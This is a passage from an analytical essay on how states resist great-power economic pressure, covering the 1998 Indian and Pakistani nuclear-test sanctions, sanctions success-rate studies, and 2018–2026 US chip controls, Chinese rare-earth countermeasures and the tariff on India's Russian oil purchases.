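Burr writes that satellite imagery could still have warned the Americans, but nobody analysed it in time. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Washington had cut back its analysis of pictures of Pokhran. An analyst apparently noticed suspicious activity about six hours before the first tests, and was waiting for a review when India announced them. An anonymous official gave CBS News a different account soon after the tests, saying that imagery specialists had at first thought the activity looked routine. The CIA's director, George Tenet, publicly admitted the failure.

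Advance warning may not be the only reason Washington's pressure worked earlier but failed in 1998. By then India also had a government more willing to take risks, a stronger economy and, in Fair's view, less time left before the test ban closed off the option. She thinks the United States could have done little to dissuade India even if it had known about the tests in advance.

Pakistan offers a partial test of this. After India's tests, everyone expected Pakistan to follow, and President Clinton sent a team to dissuade it. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* reports talk of resolving a dispute over F-16 fighters that Pakistan had paid for and Washington had refused to deliver. Pakistan still tested on 28 May. American pressure failed despite more than two weeks' notice and Pakistan's very vulnerable economy. This does not prove that a warning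 about India's tests would have been useless, because Pakistan, whose main enemy had just tested, had a stronger motive than India.

### The Glenn Amendment's automatic penalties

The tests triggered an American law known as the Glenn Amendment, after Senator John Glenn. Congress had passed an early version in 1977 and a stricter one in 1994. If a state without recognised nuclear weapons exploded a nuclear device, the president had to:

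- end most foreign aid, arms sales and other military assistance
- stop American government credits and guarantees
- oppose loans from international financial institutions
- forbid American banks to lend to that government
- block exports of certain goods and technology with nuclear uses

The president could delay the penalties for 30 days but could not waive them or lift them later. Leonard Weiss, Glenn's senior aide, traced the lack of a waiver to a version of the law approved in 1981, whose supporters did not trust President Reagan to punish Pakistan while he needed its help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Another advantage of automatic penalties, according to Morrow and Carriere, is that a government tempted to test will take a threat more seriously if the president cannot decide afterwards that carrying it out is too expensive.

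Washington had never used the law before and took until 18 June to work out the details. Fourteen other countries suspended aid, but only Japan withheld a large amount, cancelling $1.2 billion in loans to India. The world's leading economies also agreed to oppose new IMF, World Bank and Asian Development Bank loans except for humanitarian purposes. The United States needed their help because it had less than 18% of the votes in these institutions.

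### What the sanctions did to India

Morrow and Carriere measured the effect on money entering and leaving India. From April to June 1998 the net inflow was about $4.2 billion lower than in the same months of 1997, a difference of roughly 1% of India's GDP. But India began with $26 billion in foreign reserves, enough to pay for about six months of imports. It then raised more than $4 billion by selling "Resurgent India Bonds" to Indians living abroad, and by October its reserves were above their April level.

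The American government had the most control over official aid, but this aid fell only slightly, from $1,066 million in April to September 1997 to $991 million in the same months of 1998. The sanctions blocked new commitments, but the World Bank and other lenders kept paying out loans they had already agreed to, often over four to eight years. India would have felt the sanctions much more if they had lasted that long.

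Private investors caused most of the $4.2 billion fall, but they were also worried about the Asian financial crisis, a possible war with Pakistan and India's budget, so sanctions were not the only cause. Morrow and Carriere tried to separate these causes by comparing Indian shares with the rest of Asia on days with news about the sanctions. When Washington announced the details on 18 June, Indian shares fell by almost 10% relative to other Asian markets. On 10 July, after the Senate voted to exempt farm exports, they rose by about 12%.

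But Indian shares did not recover when the sanctions ended, which suggests that economic policy mattered more. Morrow and Carriere conclude that the sanctions were a relevant but not dominant cause. Their method is sensible, but changes in share prices over a few days reflect investors' fears and don't measure the damage to the economy.

The direct damage from the sanctions was uneven. American aid cuts cost India $51.3 million in 1998, a tiny amount compared with its budget. The US Export-Import Bank suspended support for about $500 million of pending sales, and builders delayed large power projects. The air force had to postpone the first flight of its Light Combat Aircraft, which used American engines and flight controls. French and Russian firms were reportedly eager to replace the American suppliers of military equipment.

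Washington also left many gaps in the sanctions. More than half of the development aid planned for India that year was exempt, as was about $92 million in food aid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*. India resisted these partial sanctions for six months, which is weaker evidence of resilience than if it had resisted everything the United States could do.

### The same sanctions on Pakistan

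Pakistan came under the same law and suffered far more. The United States had no bilateral aid left to cut, having stopped it in 1990. But Pakistan depended on an IMF programme, and $1.2 billion of it was still unpaid when Pakistan tested its nuclear weapons. The United States and other shareholders blocked the payments.

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign reserves in April 1998 | $26 billion | $1.4 billion |
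| Main official finance at risk | New project loans that would have paid out over several years | $1.2 billion from the IMF, needed soon |
| Emergency money from elsewhere | Over $4 billion in bonds | $200 million offered by the Islamic Development Bank |
| Reserves that autumn | Above the April level | $458 million in early November |

Pakistan had hoped for $1.5 billion from Arab banks and other institutions, but the Islamic Development Bank, which was arranging the package, wanted Pakistan to settle matters with the IMF and Washington first. That condition increased American leverage, even though the money would have come from other lenders. Pakistan's currency fell from 45 to 63 rupees per dollar on the open market in about ten weeks. The economy grew 3.1% that financial year, compared with the government's forecast of 6%.

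Pakistan's leaders made things worse by freezing all foreign currency accounts on the day of the tests to prevent a run on the banks, and Pakistanis abroad stopped sending money home. Even so, Morrow and Carriere find that the loss of IMF support and the panic it caused did severe damage. Lovett's point about dependence fits the comparison, since the same penalty gave Washington far more power over Pakistan, which needed the money soon, than over India.

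Severe damage still did not make Pakistan give up its weapons, and it worried the Americans. Senator Richard Lugar warned that an unstable Pakistan with nuclear weapons was not in American interests, and others feared that it might sell nuclear technology to raise cash. Washington could easily hurt Pakistan, but it could not safely use all its leverage because that risked ruining the country.

### From penalties to waivers

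Congress began to ease the sanctions within two months. Pakistan, the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat, planned to hold auctions in mid-July, and American farmers could not compete without export credits. The Senate voted 98–0 to exempt farm exports. The House followed after a debate that hardly mentioned nuclear weapons, and American farmers won the contract.

In October 1998 Congress let the president waive most of the other economic penalties for a year, and on 6 November Clinton did so for both India and Pakistan. The United States kept opposing World Bank loans to India until February 1999. In October 1999 Congress made the waiver authority permanent, days after Pakistan's army overthrew the elected government.

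These changes made the sanctions milder but gave the president more discretion. The original law imposed penalties automatically under a published rule, whereas a president with permanent waiver authority could lift them when he chose. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department welcomed the discretion because it would help in negotiations. On Lovett's definition, American power over India became more arbitrary, even though India was treated better.

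The United States lifted its remaining defence sanctions on India and Pakistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it wanted help from both countries. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open only the civilian plants to international inspection. In return, the United States would help India obtain civilian nuclear technology and fuel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, created in response to India's first test, exempted India from its usual rules in September 2008, and Bush signed the American law approving the deal on 8 October.

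India kept its weapons and did not have to join the NPT. Most of the 1998 sanctions lasted six months, but the restrictions on nuclear supplies lasted about three decades.

### Why Washington accepted a nuclear India

Sitapati attributes the deal to India's growing economy and its refusal to limit its nuclear programme, which together meant the West could not risk alienating it. India did need enough resilience to withstand the penalties until American policy changed. But resilience cannot explain the waivers of 1998 and 1999, because Pakistan was far less resilient and received the same relief under the same laws.

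American commercial interests explain those waivers better. The first exemption protected wheat sales to Pakistan, and exporters supported the later ones too. India also had a growing constituency in the United States. The number of Indian-Americans rose from 387,000 in 1980 to about 1.2 million in 1997, and by mid-1999 the India caucus in the House had 115 members. In The Diplomat's *Looking Back*, Raymond Vickery, a former American commerce official, gives this lobby and its business allies most of the credit for persuading Congress. The same groups also campaigned for the 2008 agreement.

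Presidents wanted that agreement for strategic reasons as well as because of lobbying. Some members of Congress had seen India as a hedge against China since the end of the Cold War. Senator Sam Brownback, who wrote the waiver laws, complained in 1999 that Washington rewarded China while punishing a democracy that shared American values. By 2005 the Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner, which best explains why India received an exemption that Pakistan did not. The comparison is imperfect because India also had a much larger economy, and Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist had confessed in 2004 to selling nuclear technology abroad.

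India's success is especially useful evidence because it came when the United States had no equal. The Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier since the 1960s, had collapsed in 1991, so India defied Washington in 1998 without a superpower patron. It relied on its own reserves, money from Indians abroad and weapons it had developed over decades. To win acceptance, India also needed to offer something the United States wanted, which was largely help against a rising rival. A dominant power that feared no rival would have had less reason to make an exception for India.

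## How often economic and military pressure fails

Financial pressure got Britain out of Egypt in 1956, but sanctions did not make India give up its nuclear weapons in 1998. Political scientists have tried to find out which result is more common by listing hundreds of cases and judging whether the pressure worked. Their estimates of the success rate range from 6% to 56%, mainly because they disagree about which cases to include and what counts as success. In most of these studies, most targets held out, but the lists leave out many of the governments that gave in most readily.

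### The main counts of sanctions

Researchers call the state that imposes sanctions the sender and the state it wants to influence the target. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) contains the best-known list of sanctions cases. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) examined the successes listed in an earlier edition and rejected most of them. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) introduced a larger dataset, TIES, which also includes threats that the sender never carried out.

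| Count | Period | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 1914–2000 | 174, scored as 204 | The sender got at least part of what it wanted, and sanctions helped | 34% |
| Pape | 1914–1990 | 85, after removing 30 | The target conceded something significant, and nothing else explains it better | 6% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1945–2005 | 1,412 | The target gave way partly or fully | 27% of all cases, 38% of those with known outcomes |
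| Morgan and colleagues, loose | 1945–2005 | 1,412 | The same, plus negotiated settlements | 41% of all cases, 56% of those with known outcomes |

Hufbauer and colleagues score each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two scores and count 9 or more as a success, so a case needs at least a 3 on both. They say a 9 means only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the sender partly achieved. Senders succeeded about half the time when they wanted something small, such as the release of a political prisoner, and about 30% of the time when they tried to change a regime or a major policy.

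Pape accepted only 5 of the 40 successes he checked. Of the other 35, he judged that force had decided 18, the target had conceded nothing that mattered in 8, 6 were ordinary commercial disputes, and 3 were impossible to call. He considered three of the five successes he accepted trivial, including Canada's decision not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who had worked on the original study, disputed his conclusions, and Pape defended them in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The study's 2007 edition covered more cases and again reported a success rate of 34%.

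Pape reclassifies Suez, attributing the British and French retreat to a Soviet threat of nuclear attack, and cites evidence that Eden feared a general nuclear war. The threat, made on 5 November, could help explain the cease-fire a day later. It explains the withdrawal poorly, because Britain announced that four weeks after the cease-fire, on the day before Macmillan had to publish the level of Britain's reserves. Pape's own method relies on how closely a concession follows each kind of pressure, and by that test the withdrawal looks like a success for financial pressure.

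Some of the 94% of targets outside Pape's 6% also failed to escape, because they fell to force instead of sanctions. Pape was right to separate the two, since he wanted to know whether sanctions could replace force, but a government overthrown by force has not escaped pressure. Five of his 18 force cases are coups that he says the United States sponsored, in Iran, Laos, Brazil, South Vietnam and Chile. Historians dispute how much Washington contributed to some of them, but the target government fell in all five.

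### Does more pain produce more concessions?

Pape thinks sanctions usually fail because modern states are resilient. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer, officials find substitutes for missing goods, and rulers shift the losses onto people without power. In Rhodesia, where a white minority ruled, sanctions lowered black incomes while white living standards rose. Sanctions cut Iraq's national income by 48% for more than five years in the 1990s, and it still did not give in.

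Pape also compared the economic damage in each case with the result and found no statistically significant relationship. Hufbauer and colleagues, using their own scores, found that damage to the target was among the more reliable predictors of success. Pape's test is weak evidence against this because he counted only five clear successes and three doubtful ones, and a real relationship could easily fail to show up with so few successes.

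Sanctions also succeeded more often against friendly states. Hufbauer and colleagues found that they succeeded against 46% of targets that had been on cordial terms with the sender, 33% of neutral ones and 19% of hostile ones. Most of the few successes against hostile states also involved military force or the threat of it. Friendly states have more trade and aid to lose, and they are less likely to find a rival patron or accept its help. They may also concede on one issue to protect the wider relationship.

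Friendly states were the targets most likely to yield, which counts against the view that allies tolerated American power because they could easily resist it. France and New Zealand, both friends of the United States, did defy it and came through fairly well. More than half of the friendly targets also did not yield, and some of those that did may have been asked for very little.

### Governments that give way before any penalty

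A list of imposed sanctions understates leverage because states that expect to lose have a reason to give in before sanctions are imposed. If a hegemon threatens 100 governments with the same penalty unless they drop a policy, the list leaves out every government that drops it in time.

- Fifty would lose more from the penalty than the policy is worth to them. They realise this and give way at once.
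- Ten are just as vulnerable but think the hegemon is bluffing. They suffer the penalty and then give way.
- Forty can bear the penalty and never give way.

Suppose a hegemon threatens 100 governments to make them drop a policy. Fifty give in, and it imposes penalties on the other 50, of which ten then give in. The penalties have a success rate of 20%, but the hegemon gets its way with 60 of the 100 governments it threatened. Suppose also that another 100 governments wanted the same policy but never tried it because they foresaw the threat. The hegemon then gets its way with 160 of the 200, or 80%, but no list of sanctions or threats would include the second hundred.

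Some of this effect appears in the TIES data. Morgan and colleagues count 576 cases as successes on their looser definition, and 262 of these ended before the sender had imposed anything. With unknown outcomes counted as failures, senders succeeded in 46% of the cases that never went beyond a threat and in 37% of those in which they imposed sanctions. The difference is in the expected direction but much smaller than in the example.

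One reason is that senders bluff. In the other 305 threat cases, the sender backed down, the dispute stalled, or the outcome is unknown. Also, 48% of the TIES cases are purely trade disputes, and a government that gives way over a tariff might not give way over its security.

Laws such as the Glenn Amendment threaten every state they cover with sanctions, but Morgan and colleagues include a state in TIES only once it breaks the rule. This is reasonable because most states were never going to test a nuclear device, and counting them all as successes would be absurd. But TIES also leaves out governments that may have wanted to test one and decided against it because of the threat.

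### Nuclear programmes that never started

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme once it was under way, but did deter states from starting one. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote penalties into law. After that, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade and protection mostly did not seek nuclear weapons. Those that did tended to have less to lose, so the sanctions that Washington actually imposed have a poor record.

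India, which first tested a nuclear device before these laws existed, fits this account. But the states that depended most on the United States were often allies under its protection, so they had less need for a bomb. It is hard to tell whether a government went without one because it feared losing American protection or because that protection made it feel safe.

South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection, but both still tried to acquire the means to make nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. It cancelled the purchase under American and Canadian pressure. Pape counts this among his five successes, though he finds the reasons for the decision unclear. The leverage worked even though the estimated economic damage to South Korea was nil.

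Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel. Pape says it carried on, and counts the case as a failure. But Washington made Taiwan shut down its weapons programme in 1988. Whether Taiwan kept one promise in the 1970s is therefore weak evidence of whether it could have built a bomb while depending on American protection.

West Germany was the most important ally in this position. Gene Gerzhoy argues that its leaders doubted the American guarantee and wanted a nuclear option, and that they gave up nuclear weapons partly because American officials made clear that continued protection depended on their restraint. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969.

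The date allows another explanation, because Willy Brandt had become chancellor a month earlier and wanted better relations with the East. But if Gerzhoy is right, West Germany was exposed to the threat that Washington could not credibly make against France. Withdrawing American troops would have hurt the United States too, but West German leaders could not be sure that Washington would never do it.

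### Threats of force

Todd Sechser collected about 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened to use force against another to make it change its behavior. The threats failed more often than they succeeded, although the states making them were usually much stronger than their targets. These were threats to attack, which are different from threats to stop defending a state.

Sechser suggests that great strength can make a state's threats less effective. A weak state may be willing to give up one province to avoid a war, but if it expects the stronger state to demand another, it has a reason to fight over the first. The stronger state therefore needs to make a believable promise to stop, which becomes harder as its power grows.

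His list, like the lists of sanctions, leaves out governments that complied before anyone threatened them. Some targets that refused ended up worse off. In January 1991 the threat against Iraq failed when it ignored a deadline to leave Kuwait, but an American-led army drove it out within six weeks.

### When targets could find other partners

The Global Sanctions Data Base is the largest list of imposed sanctions, and it excludes sanctions that were only threatened. *The global sanctions data base* (Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues, 2020) reported that the success rate rose until 1995 and has fallen since. The peak came soon after the Soviet collapse, when governments under pressure from Washington had fewer other states to turn to for support.

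In TIES, similarly, sanctions by several states together succeeded 51% of the time on its strict definition, compared with 31% for those by one state. This fits the idea that a rival patron makes escape easier, because a target has fewer alternatives when the major powers act together. But governments may also be more willing to join sanctions against a state that is already isolated, in which case cooperation would partly reflect the target's weakness.

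The fourth release of the database extends the list to 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, used it to study trade with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. They estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24%, relative to its trade with other countries. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than they would expect if Russia had only redirected its goods. They raise the possibility that cheaper trade with these three countries could offset Russia's losses entirely, but warn that the wartime data should be treated cautiously. Few other sanctioned countries have as much oil and gas to offer new customers.

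### Refusing a demand without leaving the relationship

These counts give some support to the claim that states had room to resist American power. Many governments refused what a stronger state wanted, and many kept refusing after it punished them. This suggests that France and India were not isolated exceptions.

But most of the counts record whether a government yielded on a particular demand, and a government can win one dispute and remain just as dependent. It can also keep its policy and live with the penalty indefinitely. Cuba's communist government has survived the American embargo for more than sixty years, but the embargo is still in force. Yalcin and colleagues find that governments seldom lift sanctions they have imposed, and that the share still in force has recently been the highest on record. Durations look shorter in TIES, where three-quarters of cases with a known end were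 over within 2.7 years, but that figure includes threats and trade disputes and leaves out unfinished cases.

The number of demands matters as well as the success rate. A dominant power that wins 30% of its disputes with a country may interfere in its affairs far more than one that wins 80%, if the first starts ten disputes a year and the second starts one. In 2023 the United States had sanctions on governments, firms or individuals in 113 countries, including several friendly ones. Most of the sanctions against friendly countries were narrow and targeted people and companies that had helped others evade sanctions.

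The sanctions datasets also estimate only the damage from particular penalties. For a close ally, that damage could be a small fraction of what it would lose by breaking with the United States altogether.

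## China and India against American tariffs and export controls, 2018 to 2026

Neither China nor India simply gave in to heavy American economic pressure after 2018. China lost access to the best American chips and still lacks it, but in 2025 its restrictions on minerals that foreign factories needed helped push Washington into cutting tariffs. The United States put an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. India bought less of the oil for a winter, and then bought more than ever before.

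### Chip controls from Huawei to the H200

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American firms from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over sales to Iran. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. Washington lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board.

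Huawei, a much larger Chinese company, held out longer. Washington blacklisted it in May 2019, so American firms needed a licence to supply it. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment, which practically every advanced chip factory uses. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best processors, stopped supplying it that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021 and in 2024 was still slightly below its 2020 level.

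Washington then moved from single companies to the whole country. The main steps since 2022, most of them described in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, were these:

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them |
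| January 2025 | Announced a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration declined to enforce |
| April to July 2025 | Blocked the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, then allowed it again |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing exports of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Required licences for five more countries and targeted Chinese use of data centres abroad |

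Nvidia's H200 is a powerful processor for training and running AI models, though the company makes better ones that it may not sell to China. Before January 2026, American officials refused applications to export the H200 to China by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the new terms. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought for use at home, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so bringing them to the United States for testing made them subject to a 25% tariff.

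Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that a House committee released. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

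By then Beijing was also restricting imports of H200 chips. It approved the first imports in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

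On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping any. She did not explain why. So by early December 2026 the United States was willing to license the H200, China was admitting very few and Nvidia had no plans to send more.

Chinese companies were short of computing power, but Beijing still restricted Nvidia's H200 chip because it wanted them to depend less on American technology. With easy access to American chips, they might have neglected domestic ones. India had faced a similar risk with its PARAM supercomputer.

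### What China built instead

China's chipmakers have had to work with older equipment. Since 2019 the Netherlands, under American pressure, has not let ASML sell them its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. In August 2023 Huawei nevertheless released a phone with a processor that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had made on a 7-nanometre process. TSMC had begun mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018.

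Huawei also designs AI processors. Its Ascend 910C can do about 780 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used in training, compared with about 990 trillion for Nvidia's H200. Those are peak figures, and the practical gap is probably wider because the H200 moves data in and out of memory faster and most AI software was written for Nvidia chips.

Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by linking many of them together, much as PARAM's engineers did. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 Ascend processors with an Nvidia system of 72 newer chips. The Huawei system could do 300 quadrillion operations a second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's. But it drew almost four times as much power, or about 2.3 times as much for each operation. China has plenty of electricity, so it can supply the extra power more easily than most countries could.

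Quantity was a bigger weakness. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Washington later licensed more than four times as many for Chinese companies in six months. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls were working, and Huawei has probably raised its output since. By August 2026 James was saying that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market, though Beijing's limits on imports had helped.

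Chinese developers also learned to get more from the chips they had. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of processor time on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the price of the hardware. A month later DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3. In the company's own tests, the new model scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition, about the same as OpenAI's best released model.

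Epoch AI, a research group, estimated early in 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This suggests that the controls had not opened a very wide gap. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 limits, so DeepSeek had managed with less American hardware but had not replaced it. It is still unknown how far behind Chinese developers would be if they had only Chinese chips.

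### Rare earths as counter-leverage

China could also withhold rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets working at high temperatures, so makers of electric motors, aircraft and weapons need them.

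Officials could produce much the same effect as a ban by processing applications slowly. In May China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Carmakers were affected first. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week that month, Suzuki suspended production of a small car in Japan, and by early June European parts makers had shut several production lines. These disruptions came within about two months, whereas Chinese firms had been adapting to the chip controls for years.

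The two governments settled the dispute in stages.

| Talks | What the United States conceded | What China conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Cut that year's new tariffs from 145% to 30% | Cut its own from 125% to 10% and promised to suspend its countermeasures |
| London, June 2025 | Lifted recent curbs on chip-design software and ethane | Promised to approve rare-earth licences faster |
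| Busan, October 2025 | Halved a 20% tariff linked to the drug fentanyl and suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to subsidiaries | Suspended a second, wider set of rare-earth controls and a ban on other minerals, and agreed to buy soybeans |

The Geneva cut is weak evidence for the power of rare earths, because tariffs of 145% were close to an embargo and were already hurting American importers. Washington's later concessions are better evidence. When it let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the bargain over magnets. Officials had previously defended the chip controls as a matter of national security and had not traded them away. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) concluded that China's export controls had helped pressure Washington to back down.

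It is less clear that rare earths won China access to Nvidia's H200 chips. Trump announced that he would allow the sales about six weeks after he met President Xi Jinping in Busan, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for them for months. He argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new American chip controls. The metals are used in semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium but only 36% of its mined antimony, so its leverage varies considerably between minerals.

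### How far the truce protected China

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two meetings produced a joint Board of Trade, a framework for cutting $30 billion of tariffs, an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. The board first met on 13 November, and a week later CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still described the tariff deal as unfinished.

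The two leaders also discussed AI in Shenzhen, but none of the reported outcomes restricted what either country could build or withhold. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish such guardrails, and that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without defining it. China's official account promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but Washington had not yet published its own account.

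American officials had tightened the chip controls again just before the summit. Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips but had been renting them in data centres in Singapore and elsewhere. The new rules of 16 November were meant to stop this. Washington also began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule on data centres "sets everyone back in China" (*Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, The Indian Express).

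China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. It could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the mineral export ban expire on 27 November, as The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* pointed out. On 24 November it instead extended the suspension for two months. The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

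China had good reasons to hold back. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that reimposing the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce. Every interruption in supply also gives other countries a reason to open their own mines and refineries, which would eventually weaken China's position. China kept some pressure on by still requiring exporters to get licences, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that sales to American military users remain forbidden.

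China's own leverage therefore won it lower tariffs and some chips, but did not stop Washington from adding new controls. It has worked better as a threat against an extreme American measure, such as a 145% tariff, than against a series of smaller ones.

### India's tariff for buying Russian oil

India imports almost 90% of its oil. It bought very little from Russia before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Western sanctions then made Russian oil cheap and India became one of the largest buyers. On 6 August 2025 Trump ordered an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because of these purchases. A separate 25% "reciprocal" tariff took effect the next day, and the oil tariff followed on 27 August, bringing the total to 50% on the goods covered. India called the tariffs unfair and said it would protect its national interests, according to Financial Express' *India-US trade deal* (2026).

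India hardly changed its purchases of Russian oil in the three months after the American tariff. Tanker counts put its imports at roughly 1.5 to 1.9 million barrels a day from August to November 2025. They fell to about 1.2 million in December, after American sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, took full effect on 21 November. The timing suggests that Indian refiners feared the sanctions, which could have cut them off from banks and insurers, more than their government feared the tariff.

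The 2026 figures come mostly from the tracking firm Kpler, as reported in Business Standard's *India cuts Russian oil imports as refiners diversify crude oil sourcing* and UA.News's *India has cut back on Russian oil purchases* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Russian oil imports, million barrels a day | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.2 | India and the United States were negotiating |
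| February | 1.05 | Trump removed the oil tariff, and the Iran war began |
| March | Over 2 | The war blocked the Strait of Hormuz |
| July | 2.8 | Imports reached a record |
| September | 1.87 | Middle Eastern supplies were recovering |
| October | 2.05 | India's spending on Russian fuels reached a record |
| November | 1.65 | Russian oil had lost much of its price advantage |

### The settlement, and whether India complied

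On 2 February 2026 Trump announced a deal that would lower the total tariff on Indian goods from 50% to 18%. Four days later, in the White House's *Modifying Duties to Address Threats to the United States* (2026), he removed the tariff imposed over Russian oil, saying that India "has committed to stop directly or indirectly importing Russian Federation oil". He told the commerce secretary to watch whether India resumed the imports and said he might restore the tariff if it did.

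The *United States-India Joint Statement* (India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, 2026) does not mention Russian oil. India agreed to reduce or remove its tariffs on all American industrial goods and many farm products. It also said it "intends to purchase" $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years. The United States promised the 18% tariff rate. If either side later changed its tariffs, the other could modify its own commitments.

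Little of this had taken effect by late 2026. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, noted that American customs officials at first kept charging the 25% reciprocal rate. Later in February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. He had used the same powers for the oil tariff, so his threat to restore it also lost its legal basis. In July Washington imposed a 10% tariff on Indian goods under another law, this time over imports made with forced labour. Several other economies faced a 12.5% rate, according to DNA India's *India-US trade deal nears final stage, but why is signing still delayed* (2026).

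India had still not signed the deal in November. Its commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said that no country could sign while American investigations might lead to further tariffs (Nandi, 2026, *India-US trade deal signing to await Washington's new tariff architecture*). India had escaped the oil tariff after a little over five months, nearly as long as the six months that most of the 1998 nuclear sanctions against it lasted. It had not yet carried out most of what it had promised in return.

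India sometimes complied with American pressure and sometimes defied it. It bought less Russian oil over the winter, and Business Standard's *India, China set for record Russian oil imports in 2026* (2026) attributes a cut early in the year to a threatened rise in American tariffs. But India never stopped buying, and by July its imports of Russian oil were more than two and a half times February's.

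That increase is weak evidence of defiance, because the United States had issued temporary waivers of its sanctions on Russia to keep the market supplied after the Iran war cut off much of the Middle East's oil. The fall in November is equally weak evidence of compliance, because Saudi and Iraqi oil had become cheaper than Russian oil, which was also expensive to ship. Sumit Ritolia of Kpler expects Indian refiners to buy more from Russia again if the discounts grow.

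### What most states lack, and whether dependence has only moved

China had a near-monopoly on materials that American factories could not quickly replace, a home market large enough to support chips worse than Nvidia's, and a government able to make companies buy those chips. Few other countries have even one of these advantages. Singapore and Malaysia host data centres that American companies want to supply, but neither could close a car plant in Chicago within two months of introducing a licensing rule, as China did.

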